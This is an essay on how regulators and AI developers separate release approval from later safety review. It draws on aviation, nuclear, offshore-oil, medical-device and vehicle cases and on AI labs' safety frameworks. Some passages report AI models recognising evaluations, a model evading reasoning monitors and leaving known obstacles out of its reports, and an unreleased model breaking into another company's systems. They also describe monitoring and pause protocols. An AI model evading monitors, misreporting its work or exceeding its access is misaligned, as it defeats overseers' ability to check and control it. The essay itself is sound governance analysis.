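Most of the drug regulators put approval and later review in neighbouring units, so their records offer little evidence about placing the two closer or further apart. Other safety regulators have tried a wider range of distances. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the officials who judged whether the plane could keep flying belonged to the same part of the US aviation regulator as those who had approved it. The US nuclear regulator once had a separate office to study what went wrong at reactors. The US government split up its offshore oil regulator after a disaster and is now merging the parts again.

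### The 737 MAX: review inside the certification service

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had sent wrong data to MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in March 2017. The Department of Transportation's inspector general's office, which checks the FAA's work, later found in an audit that the FAA didn't fully understand MCAS until after the crash.

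The FAA's aircraft certification service approves new designs and also deals with safety problems in planes that are already flying. Its certification offices assess those problems using a method called TARAM, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). In outline, an engineer estimates how often a fault will occur, how often it will lead to a crash, and how much the fleet will fly.

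The FAA first responded to the crash on 7 November with an emergency directive requiring airlines to remind pilots how to recover. The directive didn't mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site. The FAA then completed a TARAM calculation on 3 December. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA assumed that there would eventually be 4,800 MAX aircraft, that the fleet would fly for about 30 years, and that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired. Even with the directive in force, it projected more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths if nobody corrected the software.

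The FAA used this projection to decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS, rather than to ground the plane at once. It expected the fix by July 2019. Boeing told FlightGlobal that the FAA's review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance to pilots sufficient until then.

A rough calculation, which isn't the FAA's own, helps explain why the board could have thought so. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. By March 2019 there were 387 MAX aircraft. In the eight months between the directive and the expected fix, a fleet of that size would fly for about 258 aircraft-years, so the expected number of crashes was about

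258 / 9,600 ≈ 0.027,

or a chance of roughly 3%. But this depends heavily on the guess about pilots. If 10 in 100 failed to recover and everything else stayed the same, the chance would be about 24%.

The FAA had little evidence for the guess about how pilots would react. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had shared this with the FAA or with airlines. In 2023 the inspector general reported that the FAA still lacked measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to a summary by HSToday.

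The plane's approval had also relied on pilots to recover from an MCAS failure. The officials who reviewed the plane after the crash therefore reused an assumption their own organisation had already accepted, even though the crash had given them reason to doubt it. An AI developer could easily do the same. Suppose the head of product approved the memory update partly because she expected parents to check any dose against the packet. If her own team then estimates how many of the wrong doses will hurt a child, it will probably expect the same.

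### Who saw the calculation

FAA staff presented the calculation on 11 December 2018 to the review board of the Seattle certification office. It isn't clear how much further it went. The FAA wouldn't tell the House Transportation Committee who in its senior leadership had known about it. The FAA's top safety official, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff he wasn't familiar with the details. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the planes between the two crashes.

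In January 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification work began reviewing how MCAS had been approved, so it was reviewing its own work as well as Boeing's. In a draft dated 8 February, the office found that Boeing had broken no rules. It mentioned some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted, but recommended no corrective action. Someone at the FAA opened and printed the draft the day after the second crash, but the office never finished the report.

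The draft addressed the wrong question. The House Transportation Committee pointed out that Boeing could have complied with every rule and still built a dangerous plane. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a review establishing that the memory update passed all its tests. Everyone already knows it did, and the eleven wrong doses still happened.

### Why closeness doesn't explain everything

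On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane became the second 737 MAX to crash. The two accidents killed 346 people. Some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the 737 MAX because the accidents looked alike. One of them made a preliminary estimate of the risk, which an FAA official described as a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to NBC San Diego's report on the inspector general's 2023 review. Senior officials in Washington and Seattle decided to wait for better flight data. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, after every other major regulator had done so.

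These engineers worked in a certification office, yet they wanted to act sooner than managers at headquarters did. Bahrami had not taken part in the approval. He worked for an aerospace trade association during most of the certification and returned to the FAA four months after it ended. When he and his colleagues briefed members of Congress in February 2019, they described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". If the main problem had been people's attachment to their own approvals, the engineers would probably have defended the plane and Bahrami would probably have doubted it.

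Other explanations are possible. Bahrami said he relied on his team for the details, so he probably received the approvers' view of the plane even though he hadn't approved it himself. His years at a trade association that represented Boeing may also have inclined him to trust the company, though the committee's account doesn't prove this.

The inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its usual procedures, which left a lot to engineers' judgement and relied on guidance more than a decade old. A separate office following the same procedures might well have waited too.

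Foreign regulators offer a rough comparison, because they had not led the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. By 12 March 2019, those in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the plane, acting on less data than the FAA wanted. But none of them had grounded it after the first crash, when an independent reviewer could have prevented the second. The decision was also politically easier for them because Boeing wasn't a domestic manufacturer.

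### The nuclear regulator's office for operating experience

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so little harm was done, but the operators at Three Mile Island were never told about the lesson.

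The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already received reports of events like this from reactors, but it needed someone whose job was to spot the pattern in them. Seven weeks after the accident, an internal task force produced the *NRC Task Force Report on Operational Safety Data Analysis and Evaluation* (Davis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1979). The task force, whose members came from several NRC offices, including the one that licensed reactors, set out the case for each of several ways to organise this work.

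The NRC chose a separate office, the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data (AEOD). NRC's *Task I.E* describes a plan to feed information from plants, manufacturers and foreign reactors back into licensing, inspection and safety standards. AEOD ran its own analysis programme but couldn't order a plant to do anything. According to an NRC description of the agency's duties, it was the executive director who told other offices what action to take. AEOD was therefore about as far from the approvers as the FDA's drug safety office was, and it had similarly limited authority.

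One of AEOD's first investigations shows what this distance could achieve. In June 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tried to shut down a reactor, and 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go all the way in. AEOD traced the failure to water that had collected in pipes meant to be empty, and found that the instruments couldn't reliably detect it. Other reactors used similar designs, so they might have the same problem. AEOD also ran a programme that searched ordinary incidents for precursors, which are events that could have led to reactor core damage.

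An AI developer's reviewing unit could do the same with small complaints. The father's complaint about fever medicine concerns a single wrong answer. An analyst looking for precursors would ask what else the assistant might calculate from someone else's stored details, such as a loan repayment or a pregnancy due date.

### How the office closed

AEOD's responsibilities grew considerably after a reorganisation in 1987, and by 1998 they only slightly resembled its original ones, according to NRC (1998). In January 1998 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to look for efficiency savings in areas including how the agency reviewed operating data (NRC, 1999). AEOD and three other offices formed a group to study the question.

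In December 1998, the commissioners approved a plan to divide AEOD's work among other offices. The memorandum announcing this, Hoyle's *Staff Requirements* (1998), required the work to continue "with a degree of independence". The NRC abolished AEOD in January 1999 and moved the precursor programme to its research office (NRC, 1999). It also ended AEOD's annual report, as it told the plants in *RIS 99-004* (1999).

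The commissioners wanted to save effort, though they still considered the work important. This kind of unit is easy to cut because its successes are hard to demonstrate, whereas a head of product can point to a launch. If AEOD warned a plant in time, no accident followed, and nobody could prove that one would have happened without the warning.

### Davis-Besse in 2002

Three years after AEOD closed, the Davis-Besse plant had another near-accident. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick held back the pressure, according to a report published by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

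The NRC set up a task force to find out what had gone wrong. It concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to review and follow up relevant experience from other reactors. The NRC reports that the task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002 and that senior managers accepted all but two. One of the four groups of accepted recommendations dealt with how the agency assessed operating experience and included it in training.

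The dates don't fit very well with blaming the closure of AEOD. A French reactor had shown the same type of cracking in 1991, and AEOD existed for most of the following decade. Either it didn't give a strong enough warning or the other offices didn't act on one. Its closure may have made things worse, because several offices then shared a job that had belonged to one, but we can't tell from the timing alone.

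Poor analysis also had little to do with the last months of delay before the discovery. NIRS reports that NRC staff had correctly predicted cracked nozzles and leaks at Davis-Besse and wanted an early inspection. The delay came from the agency's decision to compromise with the plant's owner and let the reactor run until February 2002. A separate analysis office with advisory authority could have repeated the warning, but it couldn't have closed the plant.

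Afterwards, the NRC set up a central clearing house for operating experience inside the office that regulates reactors, rather than recreating AEOD. This put this part of the work closer to the approvers than it had been before 1999.

### Splitting the offshore oil regulator

The United States tried a larger separation after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. At the time, one agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated safety.

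The Interior Department began dividing the Minerals Management Service in May 2010. By late 2011, one bureau handled leasing and environmental review, a second handled safety and enforcement, and a third office collected the money. According to NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from an environmental campaign group, an independent commission had found that keeping leasing and safety in one agency created dangerous conflicts of interest.

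The new safety bureau was more separate from the leasing officials than AEOD was from the NRC's licensing office. It had its own director, though it and the leasing bureau answered to the same assistant secretary, and it could order companies to act. The split separated the decision to lease an area from the supervision of safety there. But the safety bureau both issued the permits for individual wells and inspected the drilling, so it also reviewed wells it had approved itself.

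Independence didn't make the safety bureau good at its job. GAO reported in 2016 that a restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in the bureau's investigations, environmental compliance work and enforcement. The bureau was still using investigation policies from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A year later, GAO called for stronger commitment from the bureau's leaders. A company that moves its reviewers to a new department will still have to write their procedures and find people who know how to investigate.

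Nor is the absence of another disaster on that scale much evidence that the split worked. Suppose such a blowout happens on average once in 30 years whatever the regulator does. The chance of getting through 15 years without one is then

e^(−15/30) ≈ 61%.

An arrangement that changed nothing would more likely than not have appeared successful.

### Rejoining it

The Interior Department announced in April 2026 that it would combine the leasing and safety bureaus again. Department of the Interior (2026) said this would improve coordination and efficiency while keeping existing safety standards. On 10 July the interior secretary signed the order creating a single Marine Minerals Administration.

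The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, gives several reasons: the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, they had to spend time coordinating, and their staff already shared buildings. It also argues that the Deepwater Horizon disaster resulted mainly from failures by companies and that the old regulator's structure was not a root cause.

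The complaints about duplication are plausible, and an AI developer would have the same problem on a smaller scale. The argument about root causes is weaker. A safety regulator exists to catch companies' failures, so the fact that a company caused the accident doesn't show that the regulator was well organised.

The department did keep revenue collection separate, specifically to avoid conflicts of interest. It thus accepted that the people who collect money from drilling shouldn't supervise its safety, but it didn't apply the same reasoning to the people who lease out the seabed. One director will now be responsible for both leasing and safety. According to the order, the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which gives the director a reason to favour leasing targets when they conflict with inspections.

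Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports objections from Democrats and environmentalists that the merger reversed reforms made after the disaster. Senior Democrats had asked GAO to investigate two days before the secretary signed the order, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

It is too soon to look for effects of the merger. The new director has nine months from July 2026 to settle the structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and a year to report on inspections. Who gets that authority may matter more than the merger itself. If safety staff can order a platform to stop work without asking anyone responsible for leasing, they will have kept much of the independence they had in a separate bureau.

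### The device centre that merged its reviewers

The FDA also decided that it had kept approval and safety review too far apart for medical devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. Its device centre used to have different offices for different stages of a product's life. Staff who approved devices had less to do with them after they went on sale, according to MedTech Dive. In 2019, the device centre combined four offices into one, the Office of Product Evaluation and Quality, which opened on 1 May. The FDA planned to finish the move by the end of September. Its drug side kept separate approval and safety offices.

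Each team in the new office specialises in a type of product, and the same team reviews a device before sale, watches for problems afterwards and deals with companies that break the rules. FDA's *Reorganization of The Center for Devices and Radiological Health* explains that the old structure let employees specialise but did not always encourage them to communicate. Jeff Shuren, who directed the centre, hoped the change would focus more attention on safety throughout a device's life. He also wrote that it would spare the centre's "customers" from dealing with several offices, which is a reasonable aim but unrelated to whether harms are discovered.

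If the person who approved an insulin pump also reviews complaints about it, she will recognise a complaint about the alarm that worried the testers, but she will also be judging her own approval. The FDA expected her knowledge to matter more than any loss of candour.

The centre had piloted the new arrangement and said that it had already helped. Medtech Insight's *Day 1* (2019) reports that the FDA gave examples of potentially harmful products it had removed from the market sooner, and of product reviews that had become safer and more efficient. These examples are encouraging, but the FDA chose them itself on the day it launched the new office. They don't include cases in which the combined teams were slower, or show how quickly the old offices would have acted.

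Nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of how quickly the centre acted on dangerous devices before and after 2019. Recall counts are as ambiguous as drug withdrawal counts. The covid pandemic also began within months of the merger and brought an unusual rush of new products.

The number of reports can mislead even more. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and be inhaled. The FDA had received 30 reports connected with the foam in the ten years to April 2021, and it received more than 100,000 in the following years. Reports rose because patients and doctors had heard about the recall, not because the danger had suddenly grown. Most of those ten years came before the merger, so the case is weak evidence about whether merging was wise, but neither a combined team nor a separate one could have acted on reports that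 manufacturers hadn't sent.

### Europe's vehicle rules after the diesel scandal

In September 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. European authorities had approved the cars. Under the EU's rules at the time, a national authority could approve a model for sale in every member state, and only that authority could withdraw the approval.

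The EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. Each member state must have an approval authority, which decides whether a vehicle model can go on sale, and a market surveillance authority, which checks vehicles already on sale. The law requires a strict separation between the two roles, but both authorities can belong to the same organisation if they manage their work independently of each other. Germany's motor transport authority does both jobs.

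The law also requires each country's surveillance authority to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, and never fewer than five. A country with two million new registrations would have to check at least 50. The authority must do these checks whether or not the approvers see a problem, whereas the FDA's drug safety reviewers mostly investigated what the approving office asked them to. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

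The diesel scandal suggests that the kind of test also matters. Researchers in the United States exposed the cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment. Even a completely independent authority would have found nothing wrong if it had repeated the official laboratory test, because the software would have recognised it. Some AI models can also tell when they are being evaluated, so a reviewing unit that reruns the approving unit's tests may get the same reassuring result, however far apart the two units are.

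The separation's effect is hard to measure because newer diesel cars could be cleaner for other reasons. The EU began requiring on-road emissions tests in 2017, and manufacturers had just seen what the scandal cost Volkswagen.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Distance between approval and review | Reviewers' authority | Access to data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Same certification service | The FAA could ground the plane | Lacked Boeing's simulator result and data on pilots' reactions | The plane flew until after a second crash |
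| Nuclear operating experience, to 1999 | Separate office in one agency | Advisory | Event reports from many reactors | Useful early findings; closed to save effort; Davis-Besse warnings not followed up |
| Offshore oil, 2011–2026 | Separate bureaus for leasing and safety, but one bureau for well permits and inspections | Could order companies to act | Its own inspections | GAO found old weaknesses in 2016; rejoined in 2026 |
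| FDA device centre, from 2019 | Same team | The team handles enforcement too | Approval and complaint records together, but dependent on manufacturers' reports | The FDA reports faster action in a pilot; no independent comparison |
| EU vehicles, from 2020 | Separate authorities, sometimes in one organisation | Can order companies to correct or withdraw vehicles | Its own tests, with a required minimum | No clear measure of the effect |

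The table doesn't show that results improve with distance, but it can't rule out an effect, because the cases also differed in other ways. AEOD was separate from the licensing office but could only advise, while the FAA's certification staff were close to the approvers and belonged to an agency that could ground aircraft. If AEOD had been able to order inspections, it might have prevented the near miss at Davis-Besse. If the FAA's reviewers had seen Boeing's simulator result, they might have grounded the MAX in December 2018 without being moved farther from the approvers.

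The reasons for each change also make it harder to tell what effect separation had. Governments separated functions after disasters, when much else was changing too, and merged them in calmer years to save effort or improve coordination. Differences between separated and merged regulators are therefore partly due to how frightened or confident the regulators were.

The cases also involve different kinds of approval. The FAA approved a particular aircraft design and then had to judge whether that design was safe. Offshore leasing officials decided where companies could drill, which is a much more distant cause of a blowout. The 737 MAX is the closest match to an AI release, and the only one of the five cases in which an outsider can follow a single decision from approval to harm to review. It is therefore the most informative of the five, but it is only one case, and Congress investigated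 it because it ended badly.

For the imagined company, I would take from these records a fairly modest preference for separation.

A reviewer outside the head of product's team is more likely to ask whether parents check doses against the packet. But she needs the conversation logs to find out, and the power to switch the feature off if parents aren't checking. If the company can make only one more change, giving an existing reviewer the logs and that power would probably prevent more wrong doses than moving her to another department.

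## Who approves and who reviews at AI developers today

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a real developer gives its reviewers the conversation logs and the power to switch a feature off. They have to piece the answer together from the company's safety framework, the system cards it publishes with new models, and any documents it has written to comply with the law. These deal mostly with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so they are a better guide to who approves a powerful model than to who would read a complaint about fever medicine.

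### How to map an arrangement

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between February and July 2026, so a description from spring 2026 may already be wrong. A system card may also cover less than its name suggests. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

A record of who does what needs precise verbs, because a committee that "oversees" a decision may have no power to change it. Sentences that begin with "we" are the least helpful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that "we determined" that two new models met its critical threshold for cybersecurity. Readers learn what OpenAI concluded, but not who concluded that or whether anybody disagreed.

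Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the father's complaint could open an incident as a support ticket. Staff would then judge how severe it is and notify the right teams, and response teams would investigate and contain the problem. But OpenAI doesn't identify who would order the memory feature turned off.

A gap like this should be recorded as "undisclosed" rather than "absent", because OpenAI may well have an engineer on duty every night with that power.

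### Who approves a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. Leadership also appoints the group's members, so the people who advise on a release depend on the people who decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above both. It oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

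At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment plans can go ahead. New models often come out between Risk Reports, and the officer is also responsible for approving those releases.

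The two of them then share their decision with Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint directors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. An extra check seems sensible here, because the argument would tempt any company that wanted to launch.

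*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also covers the policies of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok. Those policies date from 2025, and the companies may have changed their arrangements since. In the table, "undisclosed" means the company's safety framework doesn't identify the person or unit.

| Developer | Who recommends release | Who decides | Who monitors use | Who can order a rollback | To whom reviewers report | Board committee or internal audit |
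|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025–2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Response teams and automated tools | Day-to-day authority undisclosed | Undisclosed | Board committee can delay a release; internal audit undisclosed |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Staff experts draft the risk assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Methods disclosed, team undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Board and trust receive decisions; outside firm checks procedure about once a year |
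| Google DeepMind (2025) | Undisclosed | A corporate governance body, such as a safety council | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Internal councils; board's role undisclosed |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff, unit undisclosed | Executive officers or their delegates | Abuse monitoring, team undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Both |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
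| xAI (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Company may shut a system down; person undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The columns about approval are much fuller than the columns about what happens afterwards. Companies wrote these frameworks largely to explain when they would release a dangerous model, so the difference doesn't prove that they neglect the later work. But a customer or regulator can't tell from any of the six whether reviewers are independent of approvers.

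### Who can stop a model

OpenAI has the most specific rule about stopping a model, and it applies internally, mostly before release. The company described it in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Software now checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

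OpenAI aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging the activity, so a pause should come within about an hour. The activity stops unless somebody can show that it is safe, and this default matters at least as much as the speed. At the FDA, by contrast, the safety office had to persuade the approving office that a drug was dangerous, and the drug stayed on sale in the meantime.

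The research team may include people whose own experiment would have to stop, and OpenAI hasn't explained what happens if they call an alarm false and the security team disagrees. The rule also depends on an alarm that software can raise, so it wouldn't apply to the wrong doses, which break no security boundary.

xAI's 2025 framework is unusual in describing a shutdown of a system that people are already using. The company would temporarily shut a system down if keeping it running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. Readers don't learn who would make that judgement, and it would probably be a hard one to make in a hurry if nobody had settled the question beforehand.

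The table's rollback column also applies only if the developer still controls the model. Once a company has let people download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it can withdraw its own copy but not theirs, so almost all the protection has to come from the approval.

### Where one person or committee holds both jobs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest example of overlap between approval and review. The officer approves deployments, interprets the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of possible violations. An employee who thought a release was improper could therefore end up reporting it to the person who approved it.

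Anthropic has dealt with part of this problem. Staff can report anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer. The options must include at least one executive who does not report to the officer and, if the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. In February, the company added a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation (Anthropic, 2026). This may help someone who isn't sure enough to make an accusation.

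Anthropic sometimes starts using a powerful model internally between two Risk Reports. The next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable in light of new information. Few companies promise this kind of post-deployment review. But the chief executive and the officer approve the report, including its assessment of their own earlier decision.

Outside reviewers could correct for this, though the policy doesn't always require them. Anthropic must bring one in when a report covers models that can automate AI research and when the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for an outside review, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, but they receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They can publish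 criticism but can't order changes. Anthropic hopes to eventually finish the outside review before the board and the trust consider the report.

Anthropic commissions a separate outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures. The policy explicitly limits this check to procedure, so an outside firm could confirm that the right people had signed a Risk Report without assessing whether they should have signed it.

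At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, which may be a better safeguard than it sounds. Some of them will know the model well and will have had no part in approving it. They have no formal role in the decision, but the officer knows they will notice a weak argument. The Argentine loan officers became more candid once they expected someone else to look at their loans, and these readers might have a similar effect on the officer.

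OpenAI probably combines approval and review as well, at least for severe risks. It has promised to reassess a model's safeguards if new evidence emerges, but it names no reviewers besides the Safety Advisory Group and leadership. Unless there is an undisclosed arrangement, the people who assessed the safeguards before deployment would also reassess them.

OpenAI's timetable for updating safety reports also leaves a gap. Every six months, the company considers whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model about to be replaced, but the old model may stay in use, and its faults may carry over into the new one.

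Google DeepMind's framework named its AGI Safety Council, an internal committee, as one body that could approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. The council was also to review periodically how the company applied the framework. xAI planned to give each major risk an owner responsible for reducing it. That makes it clear whom to blame, but an owner who thought the risk was under control at release would presumably be the first person asked whether it still was.

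Having the same people approve a model and later review it is easier to defend for biological weapons risk than for the memory update. Only a few people at any company understand the evidence on whether a model could help someone build such a weapon, and a separate review unit might have to hire them away from the approvers. The experiments on inherited decisions suggest that these people would be modestly biased. It would still take little effort to have someone outside the original decision write the first draft of any reassessment.

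### Misuse and the model's own behaviour

After release, a developer has to watch for two things. A user may try to do harm, for example by asking for help with malware, or the model may cause harm the user never wanted, as it did to the father. A company can deal with much of the misuse by banning accounts and tightening filters. Harm the user never wanted may require changing or withdrawing the model, which means reopening the approval decision.

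Much of the published detail on monitoring after release concerns misuse. Anthropic describes filters for dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and intelligence work on attackers. It studies the model's own behaviour mainly through separate alignment assessments, which examine whether the model acts as its developers intend. Microsoft's 2025 framework combined abuse monitoring with channels for customers and staff to report concerns about a model's performance. A complaint like the father's would fit those channels, but Microsoft didn't say who would judge it.

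OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often be a better defence against harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, than testing before release. If so, approvers can do little about these risks, and most of the protection depends on people whom OpenAI's framework describes only as response teams.

The model's behaviour may also be getting harder to review. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. A reviewing unit that relied on the model's own account of its work would miss some problems.

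Approvers can also unintentionally weaken later review when they decide what to monitor. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The same misjudgement made the model seem safe enough to run and left nobody watching it. If the people who assess a model before use also choose how closely to monitor it, they will monitor least where they are most overconfident. OpenAI now requires monitoring for a whole class of powerful models, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves.

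### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating the framework and therefore California's new AI law. It argued that a model at that level needed safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

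OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The company had no definitive test of that ability, so it relied on indirect tests and on internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The experts concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the ability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. Some critics answered that the framework's wording had been clear enough.

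OpenAI and its critics could both be sincere. OpenAI's intended rule is reasonable, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to cause harm unsupervised. The critics' complaint is also reasonable, because a rule doesn't constrain a company much if the company can explain after a release what the rule really meant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment".

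The dispute is a good argument for having someone with no part in a release interpret the rules. The Safety Advisory Group advises on releases, and its judgement also helped settle whether a safeguard applied to this one. An independent reviewer might have agreed with OpenAI's reading, which would have given outsiders more reason to believe it.

OpenAI was more cautious that August, when it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Evidently, a framework can change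 what a company does even when only the company interprets it.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. It later released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes the model's protections against both misuse and misalignment as significantly stronger. The company that wanted to release Astra was also revising the standard for releasing it. An old rule may well not suit a new kind of model, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the new rule was better or just more convenient for OpenAI.

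In the same month, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each company made the judgement about its own models. Because those models differ, the companies' different conclusions don't show which has the better process.

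Anthropic's earlier record shows both the value and the limits of self-checking. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed several lapses. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, and outsiders would not easily have found the second problem. It also judged that every lapse had posed minimal risk, but readers had no way to check that judgment.

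### What the European code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to prescribing an internal structure. A developer that follows it must assign four kinds of responsibility for large-scale risks: overseeing the work, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and providing assurance, which means checking that the whole process is adequate.

The Code also describes an arrangement that would satisfy this requirement, in which a board committee or another independent body provides oversight. Executives such as the head of product manage the risks their own work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and can't also run research or product development. The head of internal audit, or someone equivalent, provides assurance. This arrangement resembles the three lines model, which divides risk work between the business,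 risk staff and auditors.

This separates risk staff from product staff but still allows the same person to approve a release and review it later. For example, a chief risk officer could recommend a release in March and judge the complaints about it in April. The Code also puts the executives who manage a risk in charge of the response to serious incidents. Under the Code, the head of product at the imagined company could lead the response to harm from her own launch.

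The duties after release are more exact. A developer must send regulators a first report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. If one of the wrong doses had put a child in hospital, the imagined company would probably have had to report it. But reporting wouldn't fix the assistant, which would give another 3,000 wrong doses in fifteen days, so the company would still need someone with the power to act sooner.

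OpenAI has assigned oversight under the Code to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which provides its models in the EU. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what that board could do if it disagreed with leadership in San Francisco about a model already in use.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first law in the country to make large AI developers publish details of how they prevent public safety risks. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, called this threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

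The law mainly requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and what internal governance ensures that these processes are followed. California lets the company choose its governance, so a developer could comply by publishing a plan for the same committee to approve releases and review them, provided it followed the plan. Breaking a published framework can now mean breaking the law, which is why the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex had legal force.

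SB 53 contains one small rule about independence. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously and pass those reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to pass it to that person. This protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't determine who judges an ordinary signal of harm.

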